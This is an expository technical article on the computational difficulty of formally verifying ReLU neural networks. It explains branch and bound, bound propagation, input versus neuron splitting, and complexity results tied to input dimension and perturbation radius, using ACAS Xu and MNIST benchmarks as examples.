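# How input dimension and perturbation radius affect the difficulty of verifying neural networks

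## What a verifier is asked and how it searches

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves correctly. A verifier tries to prove that a stated property holds at every point in a region containing infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks the network's answers on a finite number of inputs. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input from the region on which the property fails.

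The best-known early example of neural network verification is collision-avoidance software for aircraft. Certification of such systems had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that no such sample can rule out a fault between the sampled points, and they built a verifier that could. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and the amount differs enormously between queries, even on the same network. Much of the difference comes from how many input coordinates the query allows to vary, and how far.

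### The network and the property

A feedforward network reads a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is its input dimension, and passes them through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. The result, *z*, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to *z*. In the networks most relevant here, this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, *z*). A neuron is on when *z* is positive and outputs *z*, and it is off when *z* is negative and outputs zero.

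A neuron is linear in each of its two states, so once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is easy to minimise over a box. Verification is difficult because neurons switch between on and off as the input moves. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete.

The input region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A very common box is the l-infinity ball, which has a centre point *a* and a perturbation radius ε and contains every *x* with |*xᵢ* − *aᵢ*| ≤ ε for all *i*. It is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so all the coordinates can move by the full ε at the same time. A region may also fix some coordinates, which makes the free dimension, the number of independent quantities that can vary, smaller than *d*.

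*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) converts all properties to a single form. If a property requires a weighted sum of the outputs to exceed a threshold *b*, an extra neuron at the end of the network computes the sum and subtracts *b*, so the requirement becomes that the neuron's output is positive. If several requirements must hold together, additional ReLUs compute the smallest of their margins, and if any one of them is enough, the ReLUs compute the largest. The verifier must then determine whether the resulting single-output network *f* satisfies *f*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in the region.

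A verifier needs to determine only the sign of the minimum of *f* over the region, not its exact value. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. If it is zero or negative, any point where *f* attains it is a counterexample.

Bunel and colleagues classify algorithms by which properties they can settle. A search for adversarial inputs can refute false properties but never prove true ones. An incomplete verifier proves some of the true ones and gives no answer on the rest. Only complete methods can settle every property, and in practice they too have a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual competition, in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of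 time scores zero.

### Bounds, unstable neurons and the triangle

The basic operation in nearly all current verifiers is to compute a guaranteed lower bound on *f* over the region. To get it, the verifier first needs bounds *l* and *u* on the value *z* of each neuron inside the network, with *l* ≤ *z* ≤ *u* for every input in the region.

The crudest method, interval arithmetic, pushes ranges forward one layer at a time and forgets that different neurons depend on the same inputs. Bound propagation keeps more of that dependence. For each neuron it derives one linear function of the input that lies below *z* everywhere on the region and another that lies above. On an l-infinity ball with centre *a*, a lower function with coefficients *A₁*, …, *A_d* and constant *c* gives the bound

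*l* = *A*·*a* + *c* − ε(|*A₁*| + … + |*A_d*|),

a formula that Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, state for every layer. The radius multiplies a sum that has one term for each input coordinate, so both of the features at issue enter the calculation at its first step.

If *l* ≥ 0, the neuron is on across the whole region, and if *u* ≤ 0, it is off. In both cases it is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If *l* < 0 < *u*, the bounds don't determine the neuron's state, and it is called unstable. Because this depends on the computed bounds, a neuron that never switches can still count as unstable when its bounds are loose. Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so for a query with *U* unstable neurons, a search that distinguishes the states may have to cover 2^*U* cases in the worst case.

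For an unstable neuron the usual remedy is a relaxation, a simpler convex set that contains everything the neuron can do. Plot the ReLU's output against *z* between *l* and *u*. The graph runs flat along zero from *l* to 0 and then climbs at 45 degrees to the point (*u*, *u*). Now draw a straight line from the left end of the graph to the right end. The graph and the line enclose a triangle with corners at (*l*, 0), (0, 0) and (*u*, *u*), and the relaxation allows the output to lie anywhere inside it:

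max(0, *z*) ≤ output ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

Ehlers introduced this constraint in 2017 with the tool Planet, and it is often called the Planet relaxation. The triangle is tallest at *z* = 0, where its height is −*ul*/(*u* − *l*). Replacing every unstable neuron this way makes minimising *f* a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. Bound propagation uses a version that takes less computation, keeping the sloping upper edge but replacing the two lower edges with a single line through the origin, with a slope between 0 and 1. Any lower bound from either version is sound, because the true graph lies inside the relaxed set. The bound may be below the true minimum, because the set also contains outputs that no input produces.

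A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, a small variation on the running example in Bunel and colleagues, makes this concrete. Let both inputs range over [−2, 2] and let

*f*(*x*) = 5.5 − ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*).

The true minimum is 1.5, which *f* takes everywhere on the edge *x₁* = 2, so the property holds. Both pre-activations range over [−4, 4], so both neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic lets each ReLU reach 4 independently and gives a lower bound of 5.5 − 8 = −2.5, although no input drives both to 4 at once. The triangle relaxation caps each output at (*z* + 4)/2. The two caps add up to *x₁* + 4, which is at most 6, so the bound improves to 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. Because this bound is still negative, the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

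### Branch and bound

When one bound is too loose, complete verifiers split the problem and try again on the parts. This general scheme is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem, and works through it as follows.

1. **Bound.** Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on *f* over it.
2. **Prune.** If the bound is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample. Discard it.
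3. **Check.** Otherwise evaluate the real network at some points of the subproblem. If *f* is zero or negative at any of them, stop: that point is a counterexample.
4. **Split.** If no such point turns up, divide the subproblem in two, put both parts on the list, and go back to the first step.

When the list of subproblems is empty, the verifier has proved the property. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers with different origins, including Reluplex and Planet, are instances of this scheme that differ in how they bound, how they split and which subproblem they take next. Their own implementation takes the subproblem with the lowest bound first. It finds candidate counterexamples by random sampling, or by running the network on the input at which the linear program reached its minimum.

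Current tools run two quick steps before splitting a query into subproblems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points, then makes a single pass of bound propagation, and starts splitting only if neither step resolves the query. It can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor, so the running time of a hard query is roughly the number of subproblems times the time needed to bound one, divided by the number the hardware can process in parallel.

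Two methods are common for the fourth step. Input splitting halves the range of one input coordinate, which divides the box into two smaller boxes. The simplest rule is to choose the coordinate with the widest range. Activation splitting keeps the box unchanged and splits on an unstable neuron, adding the constraint *z* ≥ 0 to one part, where the neuron is on, and *z* ≤ 0 to the other, where it is off. Much of the literature calls this ReLU splitting or neuron splitting.

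Either method completes the proof in the small example. Halving the range of *x₁* gives a bound of about 2.83 where *x₁* is negative and about 0.17 where it is positive. Both exceed zero, so the proof takes three bound computations, counting the first. If the verifier instead splits on the first neuron, the off case gets a bound of 1.5 and needs no further splitting, but the on case stays at −0.5. Splitting the on case on the second neuron gives 1.5 on both sides, for five computations in all. This difference is particular to the example, which has only two neurons. On real networks, the gap can be very large and can favor either method.

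### Two standard cases

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft variant of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large to fit easily on certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The state of an encounter has seven components. The designers limited the previous advisory to five values and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to nine, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five components as inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all. Its five outputs score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong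 turn to either side), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks mostly cover large parts of the flight envelope. The first limits the clear-of-conflict score when an intruder is more than about 55,900 feet away and flying much more slowly than the drone, at any angle and on any heading. The seventh requires that the network never advise a strong turn, and it covers essentially every state the network can receive, with distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, both angles through the full circle and the whole range of speeds. Others are narrower, such as the fourth, which places the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost dead ahead, and fixes its heading so that only four of the five inputs can vary. Reluplex proved the fourth property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in about five minutes each on average.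 It ran out of time on the seventh, which involves a single network, and its developers attributed this to both the large input region and the particular network. ACAS Xu remains a standard benchmark, and searches on it can still be long. Zhou and colleagues report about 7.2 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN without their improvements.

A different sort of query concerns image classifiers. MNIST images are greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that classifies them has 784 inputs. A benchmark that Bunel and colleagues built uses a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers, of 3,136 and 1,568 ReLUs, and two fully connected layers, the first with 100 ReLUs, for a total of 4,804. The region is an l-infinity ball around one test image, so every pixel can change at once, each by at most the radius. The radii run from 0.14 to 0.175, on a scale where 0 is black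 and 1 is white. The property to verify, called local robustness, is that the label the network gives the centre image outscores the other nine labels everywhere in the ball. Solving a single linear program on this network takes more than two seconds, so a verifier can solve fewer than 1,800 of them in sequence within the benchmark's one-hour limit.

Tool builders treat the two cases differently. In Kaulen and colleagues, the team behind PyRAT, which placed third in 2025, reports that it branches on the inputs for smaller networks and problems and on the neurons for larger ReLU networks. The contrast between ACAS Xu and MNIST does not by itself show why, because the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the shape of the region all change at once. The radius, however, can be varied while the network and the image stay fixed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this on MNIST classifiers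 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and found that the number of ReLUs they could not prove stable rose with the radius, on one network quite abruptly once the radius passed about 0.1. The problem is to separate the effect of the number of free coordinates on the size of the search from the effect of the radius.

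## Worst-case cost as the number of inputs grows

If the input region can be arbitrarily large, the radius no longer matters, and the worst-case question is how a verifier's work grows with *d* alone. Each on/off pattern that some input produces corresponds to one piece of the input space, on which the network is linear. A simple complete verifier can therefore list the pieces and, for each one, solve a linear program that minimises *f* over the part inside the input region. Its running time is roughly the number of pieces times the time for one linear program.

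### Counting the pieces of one layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a hyperplane, the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. With two inputs, each hyperplane is a line. Three lines that form a triangle cut the plane into seven pieces, so only seven of the 2^3 = 8 on/off patterns occur. The eighth would require a point on the opposite side of all three lines from the triangle, and no such point exists.

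The general count follows by adding hyperplanes one at a time. The hyperplanes already in place cut the new one into pieces, just as they would cut a space of *d* − 1 dimensions, and each of those pieces slices one existing region in two. Adding this up for *n* neurons gives at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

pieces, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *n*. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky (1975). A one-layer network reaches this maximum whenever its hyperplanes are in general position, which randomly chosen ones are. For 300 neurons, the number of neurons in an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives:

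| Inputs (*d*) | Most pieces for one layer of 300 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 150 | just over half of 2^300 |
| 300 or more | 2^300, about 2.0 × 10^90 |

While *d* is much smaller than *n*, the number of on/off patterns that can occur is close to *n*^*d*/*d*!, a polynomial in *n* of degree *d*. Once *d* reaches *n*, every pattern can occur.

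This kind of enumeration is practical at very low dimension. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, needed the exact maximum of small networks with three inputs and 32 neurons over a box. The maximum must lie at a point where three of the 32 neuron boundaries and six box faces meet, so there are C(38, 3) = 8,436 triples to check, compared with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) on/off patterns. Soltanalian also ran a general-purpose optimiser on 44 of the networks, and the two answers agreed to within 10^-14.

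The bound of 2^*U* cases for a search through neuron states does not involve *d*, but it doubles with each additional unstable neuron. Each additional input multiplies *n*^*d* by *n*. With five inputs, doubling the width of the layer multiplies *n*^*d* by 32, but it squares 2^*U* if all the neurons are unstable.

With 5 inputs and 300 unstable neurons, nearly all of the 10^90 patterns are empty, and a method that exploits the low dimension can skip them. With 784 inputs, there may be no empty patterns. The estimate *n*^*d* is about 10^1942, so 2^300 is a much tighter bound. This is one reason to expect verifiers to work on the inputs when there are few of them and on the neurons when there are many, though these estimates count linear pieces, and halving a box is a different operation from listing them.

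### What depth adds

ACAS Xu's 300 neurons are arranged in six layers of 50, and depth changes the count. Within each piece left by the earlier layers, the next layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so that layer cuts the piece with hyperplanes as before. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a layer of *n* neurons divides each existing piece into at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*) pieces, where *k* is the dimension of the set of values that reaches the layer and is at most *d*. For 50 neurons and five inputs the sum is 2,369,936, so the bound for all six layers is its sixth power, about 1.8 × 10^38 pieces.

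This is only an upper bound, but Montúfar and colleagues constructed networks showing that depth can produce growth of this kind. If *p* neurons all read the same coordinate, adding their outputs with alternating signs and suitable weights gives a zigzag that runs between 0 and 1 *p* times. This maps *p* neighbouring intervals onto a single one, so whatever the next layer computes on that interval is repeated *p* times across the input. With five inputs and ten neurons for each, one layer maps 10^5 small cubes onto one cube, and the next layer can do the same. Five such layers and a sixth that cuts the final cube give at least 2.4 × 10^31 pieces, in a network with the same shape as ACAS Xu's.

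Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn the layer-by-layer picture into an algorithm. It keeps a list of pieces, each stored as a set of linear inequalities together with the linear function that the network computes there. For each new layer it cuts every piece on the list along the new hyperplanes, uses linear programming to discard combinations that contain no region of full dimension, and stores the rest. At the end it intersects each piece with the input region and solves one linear program for each output constraint. The total time is

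*n*^((*L* − 1)*d*) × a polynomial in *N*,

where *n* is the width of the network, *L* is the number of layers including the output layer, and *N* is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property. The exponent is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs, which makes 30 for ACAS Xu. If *L* and *d* are both fixed, this is polynomial time, though the degree of the polynomial may be enormous.

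### Why *d* stays in the exponent

A better kind of algorithm would confine *d* to a separate factor, with a running time such as 2^*d* times a fixed polynomial in *N*. Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. There was some reason to hope that verification is fixed-parameter tractable, because a closely related problem is. The related problem is to decide whether two different inputs to a single ReLU layer can give the same output. For a layer of *m* neurons, the obvious method takes time of order 2^*m* or *m*^*d*, whichever is smaller. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives a search that switches neurons on one at a time and considers at most *d* + 1 candidates at each of at most *d* steps. For *d* = 5 that is at most 6^5 = 7,776 branches, however many neurons the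 layer has.

The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues leaves little hope of this for verification. It studies positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for some input. With the sign reversed, this is the search for a counterexample. Positivity for networks with *L* layers is W[*L* − 1]-hard when *d* is the parameter. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems, each containing the one before, whose hardest problems most researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], including finding a clique, a set of *k* nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other, with *k* as the parameter. Positivity is already W[1]-hard for two layers, meaning a single hidden layer, and each further layer raises the hardness by one class.

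The proof for a single hidden layer turns a clique problem into a network with *k* inputs. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes are coloured with *k* colours contains a clique with one node of each colour.

1. Give every node a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 work, for example.
2. Assign one input to each colour. Build a function of that input that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike of height 1 at the label of each node of that colour. A spike takes three ReLUs.
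3. For each pair of colours, build a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike wherever the sum matches an edge of the graph. Because the sums are all different, each one identifies a single edge.
4. Add everything up.

With three colours there are three node functions and three edge functions, so the output can reach 6 only if the three inputs select three nodes that are all joined to each other. If no such triangle exists, at least one of the six functions is zero at every input point, and the output never exceeds 5. Checking whether the output stays at or below 5 would therefore solve the clique problem, on a network with only as many inputs as the clique has nodes. The construction uses only a few modest-sized weights per neuron and works over an ordinary box, so sparse weights, small weights and bounded regions don't remove the difficulty.

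A sharper lower bound follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved but widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values for *v* variables that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(*v*), where the exponent grows more slowly than *v*. Under this assumption, finding a clique of *k* nodes requires an exponent proportional to *k*, and the construction extends this requirement to network verification. For any fixed number of layers, verification therefore takes time *n*^Ω(*d*) in the worst case, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, *d*. This means that enumerating the pieces is close to the best possible in its dependence on *d*.

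The exponent could grow in proportion to *d* and still be smaller than *d*, and Froese and colleagues list as open whether an exponent of *cd* with *c* below 1 is achievable. This would make a large difference at five inputs. For 300 neurons, *n*^5 is 2.4 × 10^12, while *n*^2.5 (*c* = 1/2) is about 1.6 million.

### One input and many layers

A network with few inputs is easy to verify in principle only when the number of layers is also fixed. Froese and colleagues proved that positivity is NP-hard even for *d* = 1 when depth is unlimited, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

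Their proof packs several numbers into one input as digits. If the input is 472, for example, the first layer has nine pairs of neurons, with thresholds at 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Each pair's output rises steeply from 0 to 1 just below its threshold and then stays at 1, so the nine outputs add up to 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and treats the remaining 72 the same way. After *k* hidden layers the network has recovered *k* separate numbers, and it can then behave like a network with *k* inputs. The *k* numbers can also be spread over *d* inputs, which takes about *k*/*d* layers to unpack. By balancing the number of inputs against the number of layers, Froese and colleagues also ruled out, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a running time whose exponent is only proportional to *L* + *d*.

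Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer, if depth can grow. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Its complexity for widths of two and three is an open question.

The construction writes a true/false assignment as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot extract binary digits, which would require a jump from 0 to 1 as the input crosses one half. The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps in which the function can change gradually. A small block of layers strips off the leading digit if it is valid and signals an error otherwise. Repeating the block once for each of *v* variables singles out 2^*v* points in the interval, one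 for each assignment.

The construction requires extreme precision because it includes ramps whose width shrinks rapidly with the size of the formula. For three variables and eight clauses, the published setting makes them 2^-256 wide, about 10^-77. The corresponding slopes are near 10^77, far above the largest number that a standard 32-bit floating-point format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38. This result therefore rules out a general guarantee but casts little doubt on networks that people train and deploy. The same objection does not apply to the clique construction, which uses a few small weights.

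### From the worst case to a particular query

A worst-case bound describes the hardest network of a given size, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a network with random weights and biases has on average at most (*T* × number of neurons)^*d*/*d*! pieces per unit of input volume, where *d* is the number of inputs and *T* is a constant. The network's depth does not appear in this bound. Over the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick expect about (number of neurons)^*d*/*d*! pieces, the same as for one layer. For 300 neurons and five inputs this is 2.0 × 10^10, more than twenty orders of magnitude below what folding can achieve.

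They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted pieces on two-dimensional slices of the input space, each passing through the origin and two training images. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, dipped a little, and recovered over 20 passes through the data, but it never grew exponentially. Networks trained to memorise data behaved much the same. These counts are averages over two-dimensional slices, so they don't give a piece count for ACAS Xu. They do suggest that gradient descent rarely finds the coordinated weights that folding requires. Even the lower estimate is very large for images, at about 10^956 pieces for a fully connected network with 784 inputs and 4,804 neurons.

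Adding a little random noise to a network's weights and biases does not, in general, make verification easy. Soltanalian proved this by building a one-hidden-layer network from a 3-SAT formula, with an input for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. The gap between a true property and a false one widens in proportion to the number of clauses, so random noise with a standard deviation of 2^-11 on every weight and bias almost never changes the answer. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. The number of inputs grows with the formula, and the theorem does not rule out polynomial algorithms when the input dimension is fixed or the number of unstable neurons is bounded. Soltanalian notes that it does not predict running times on trained networks.

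The other reason for caution is that branch and bound does not visit every piece. A lower bound above zero proves the property for every piece in a subproblem at once. In the earlier two-neuron example, the boundaries of the neurons cut the square into four pieces. Halving the range of *x₁* left three of them in each half, yet one bound per half finished the proof. The 7.2 million subproblems that Zhou and colleagues counted on ACAS Xu are thousands of times fewer than 2.0 × 10^10. The number of subproblems a query needs depends on how loose the bounds are, how far the property is from failing, and how many pieces fall inside the region at its radius, and *d* alone does not determine any of these.

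## What halving an input coordinate achieves

Input splitting works because a verifier can compute tighter bounds on a small box than on a large one. How much halving one coordinate tightens them depends largely on how many coordinates can vary.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate the method on a network that computes a steering angle from the distance *x* to an intruder and its angle of approach *y*:

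*f*(*x*, *y*) = ReLU(2*x* + 3*y*) − ReLU(*x* + *y*).

The steering angle must not exceed 20 when *x* lies in [4, 6] and *y* in [1, 5]. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11], so the steering angle is at most 27 − 5 = 22, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then halves the range of *y*. For *y* in [1, 3], the neurons lie in [11, 21] and [5, 9], and the steering angle is at most 16. For *y* in [3, 5], they lie in [17, 27] and [7, 11], and the steering angle is at most 20. Both bounds are within the limit, so the proof is complete. If the verifier had halved *x* instead, the bound for *x* in [5, 6] would have been 27 − 6 = 21, and the search would have had to continue.

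Wang and colleagues built a verifier called ReluVal around this loop, and it looks for counterexamples at the midpoint of each undecided box. Because the boxes always cover the whole region, the search can also map where a property fails. In one ACAS Xu query, only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces, proved 163,915 of them safe, and located the change from safe to unsafe at about 6,402 feet.

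### One cut reaches every layer

The cut on *y* tightened the ranges of both neurons. In a deep network, a cut tightens the range of every neuron that depends on the coordinate. Narrower ranges in one layer give smaller triangles there, which in turn narrow the ranges in the next layer. Bunel and colleagues count this as an advantage over activation splitting, because fixing a neuron does not necessarily tighten anything in the layers before it. A halved box also always contains inputs, whereas activation splitting can produce a combination of neuron states that no input satisfies, and the verifier then has to detect the contradiction.

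A cut can tighten a neuron's relaxation without making the neuron stable. In the earlier example, with *f* = 5.5 − ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), halving the range of *x₁* left both neurons unstable in both halves, but it reduced the height of both triangles from 2 to 4/3, which was enough for the proof. One cut can also make many neurons stable at once.

The true minimum of *f* over half a box is never lower than over the whole box, but the computed bound can be lower. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) attributes this to relaxations that choose the lower edge of each triangle by a heuristic. A cut can shrink the triangle at one neuron but also change which edge is chosen there, which may loosen the bounds of later neurons. The paper's solution is to store the parent box's bounds for both interior and output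 neurons, and to replace a bound only when the new one is tighter. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the verifier also records combinations of neuron states that it has shown to be impossible on a box and reuses them on both halves, where they must also be impossible.

### Why the gain fades as *d* grows

A neuron in the first layer computes *z* = *w₁x₁* + … + *w_dx_d* plus a constant. If coordinate *xᵢ* has a range of length *Rᵢ*, the interval for *z* has width

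|*w₁*|*R₁* + … + |*w_d*|*R_d*.

Halving the range of *x_k* removes |*w_k*|*R_k*/2 from this sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. When all *d* terms are equal, this reduces the sum by a fraction 1/(2*d*), which is 10% for five inputs and about 0.064% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Halving the range of *x_k* tightens only one end of a neuron's interval in each half. If *w_k* is positive, the half with the smaller values of *x_k* has a lower *u* and the same *l*, and the other half has a higher *l* and the same *u*. An unstable neuron becomes stable only if the end that moves crosses zero. If zero is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval and every coordinate contributes equally to the interval's width, one cut stabilises about one in ten of the unstable first-layer neurons in each half when *d* = 5, and about one in 1,568 when *d* = 784.

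Each level of cuts doubles the number of boxes. If the verifier halves the coordinates in turn, the first-layer intervals shrink as follows.

| Halvings on each branch | Boxes | Width left, *d* = 5 | Width left, *d* = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 32 | 50% | 99.68% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 25% | 99.36% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.25% | 98.72% |

Halving the width of every interval in the first layer requires halving every input coordinate, which produces 2^*d* boxes, or 32 for five inputs and about 10^236 for 784. A branch-and-bound search can prune many boxes before it has halved every coordinate, but on an image the early splits tighten the bounds so little that it can prune few of them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites this exponential growth as the reason input splitting is intractable for image classification.

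The calculation is exact only for the first layer. Deeper neurons have bounds of the same form, with the coefficients of their linear lower and upper functions in place of the weights, but those functions also improve as the triangles in earlier layers shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that if the verifier divides every coordinate into *N* equal parts, the network's computed output range exceeds the true one by at most 2*Lw*/*N*, where *w* is the widest edge of the original box and *L* is a constant that limits how fast the computed range can widen with the box. Covering the region takes *N*^*d* boxes, so halving this bound multiplies the number of boxes by 2^*d*, the same factor as before.

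### When a few coordinates matter most

The 1/(2*d*) estimate assumes that all the terms |*wᵢ*|*Rᵢ* are equal. In general, a cut removes a fraction of the width equal to half the chosen coordinate's share of the sum. If ten of a network's 784 inputs account for 90% of the sum, halving each of those ten once produces 1,024 boxes and removes 45% of the width, compared with 0.64% when the terms are equal. A coordinate that the query holds fixed has *Rᵢ* = 0 and contributes nothing to the sum.

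Halving input coordinates helps only if the same few coordinates matter for most of the unstable neurons. This condition can fail in the first layer of a convolutional network. If each neuron there reads a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, halving one pixel's range narrows the bounds by about 3% for neurons whose patch contains that pixel and doesn't change them for the rest of the layer.

Sometimes a coordinate needs no more cuts. ReluVal bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input. If the derivative keeps the same sign across a box, the output only rises or only falls with that input, so its extreme values lie at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks those ends instead of cutting the range. Wang and colleagues found that this reduced running time by 16.9% on average.

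### Choosing the coordinate

Halving the longest edge takes little compute, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that it ignores how the network depends on each input. The choice of edge also depends on the units, because a distance in feet spans a larger range of numbers than an angle in radians unless the designers rescale them. On an l-infinity ball, the rule initially does not determine which coordinate to halve, because every edge has the same length 2ε. The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* still uses the rule, halving the widest coordinate whenever a query times out.

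ReluVal estimates influence instead. It passes backwards through the network and replaces the derivative of each ReLU by 0 if the neuron is off, by 1 if it is on, and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. This bounds how steeply the output can change with each input. ReluVal multiplies each bound by the input's range and cuts the input with the largest product. In the steering example, where both neurons are always on, the slopes are 1 for *x* and 2 for *y*, and the products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would cut *y*, which is the cut that finished the proof. Wang and colleagues found that choosing cuts by influence, rather than in a fixed sequence, reduced the average depth of the search tree by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96%. The saving in time is larger because each extra level can double the number of boxes.

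Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that a steep slope may be a poor guide to which axis to cut. The limit on the slope can be very loose, and even where the network attains it, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box. They propose that the rule should instead shrink the triangles, which cause the error in the bounds. Their method computes *l* and *u* for each neuron with linear programs. The solver also returns a shadow price for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes when the constraint moves slightly. They use these rates to estimate how moving one face of the box to the centre would change every neuron's *l* and *u*, and they cut along the axis that gives the smallest total of −*ul* over the unstable neurons. The quantity −*ul* is the numerator in the formula for the triangle's height, and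 it reaches zero when the neuron becomes stable.

On ACAS Xu, the shadow-price rule was faster than the gradient rule on eight of the ten properties. It reduced the number of boxes from 464 to 164 on the third property and from 5,241 to 4,541 on the first. It also settled the sixth property, which the gradient rule did not settle within its three-hour limit. On the eighth, it used more boxes, 245 compared with 95.

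Kern and colleagues reach a similar target with less computation, using the lower and upper linear functions that bound propagation already supplies for each neuron. Halving *xᵢ* improves each function's bound by half the range times the size of its coefficient, in one half or the other. Their score for *xᵢ* is therefore

(*Rᵢ*/2) × the sum, over all unstable neurons, of the two coefficients' absolute values.

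This score is the quantity from the width calculation, summed over the neurons that still cause error. With it, the verifier settled 178 of 180 ACAS Xu queries in about 53 seconds in total, compared with 177 in about 346 seconds without it. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) also replaces the network's own slope, ranking inputs by how strongly each contributes to the size of the computed output set. This ranking beat the ordinary gradient on ACAS Xu and on a set of language-processing queries.

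BaBSB, a method by Bunel and colleagues, takes the more direct approach of trying every cut. For each coordinate, it halves the box, computes a quick lower bound on *f* in each half, and records the lower one, since the half with the lower bound determines how much work remains. It then cuts the coordinate with the highest recorded value. The quick bound needs only one backward pass because it reuses the neuron bounds already computed for the parent box. After choosing a cut, BaBSB recomputes the bounds in the two halves with linear programs.

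Trying every cut takes 2*d* quick bounds for each decision, which is 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an MNIST image. Shadow prices also take more computation as *d* grows, since the method needs a rate for each pair of a neuron and a face of the box. The gradient rule and the coefficient score avoid separate trials because one pass gives values for all inputs. On an image, however, even the best of 784 cuts may remove very little, so careful selection can take a lot of computation for a small gain.

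### Cuts along a neuron's boundary

All these rules cut parallel to an axis. Some networks defeat such cuts however cleverly the verifier chooses them. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1:

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*).

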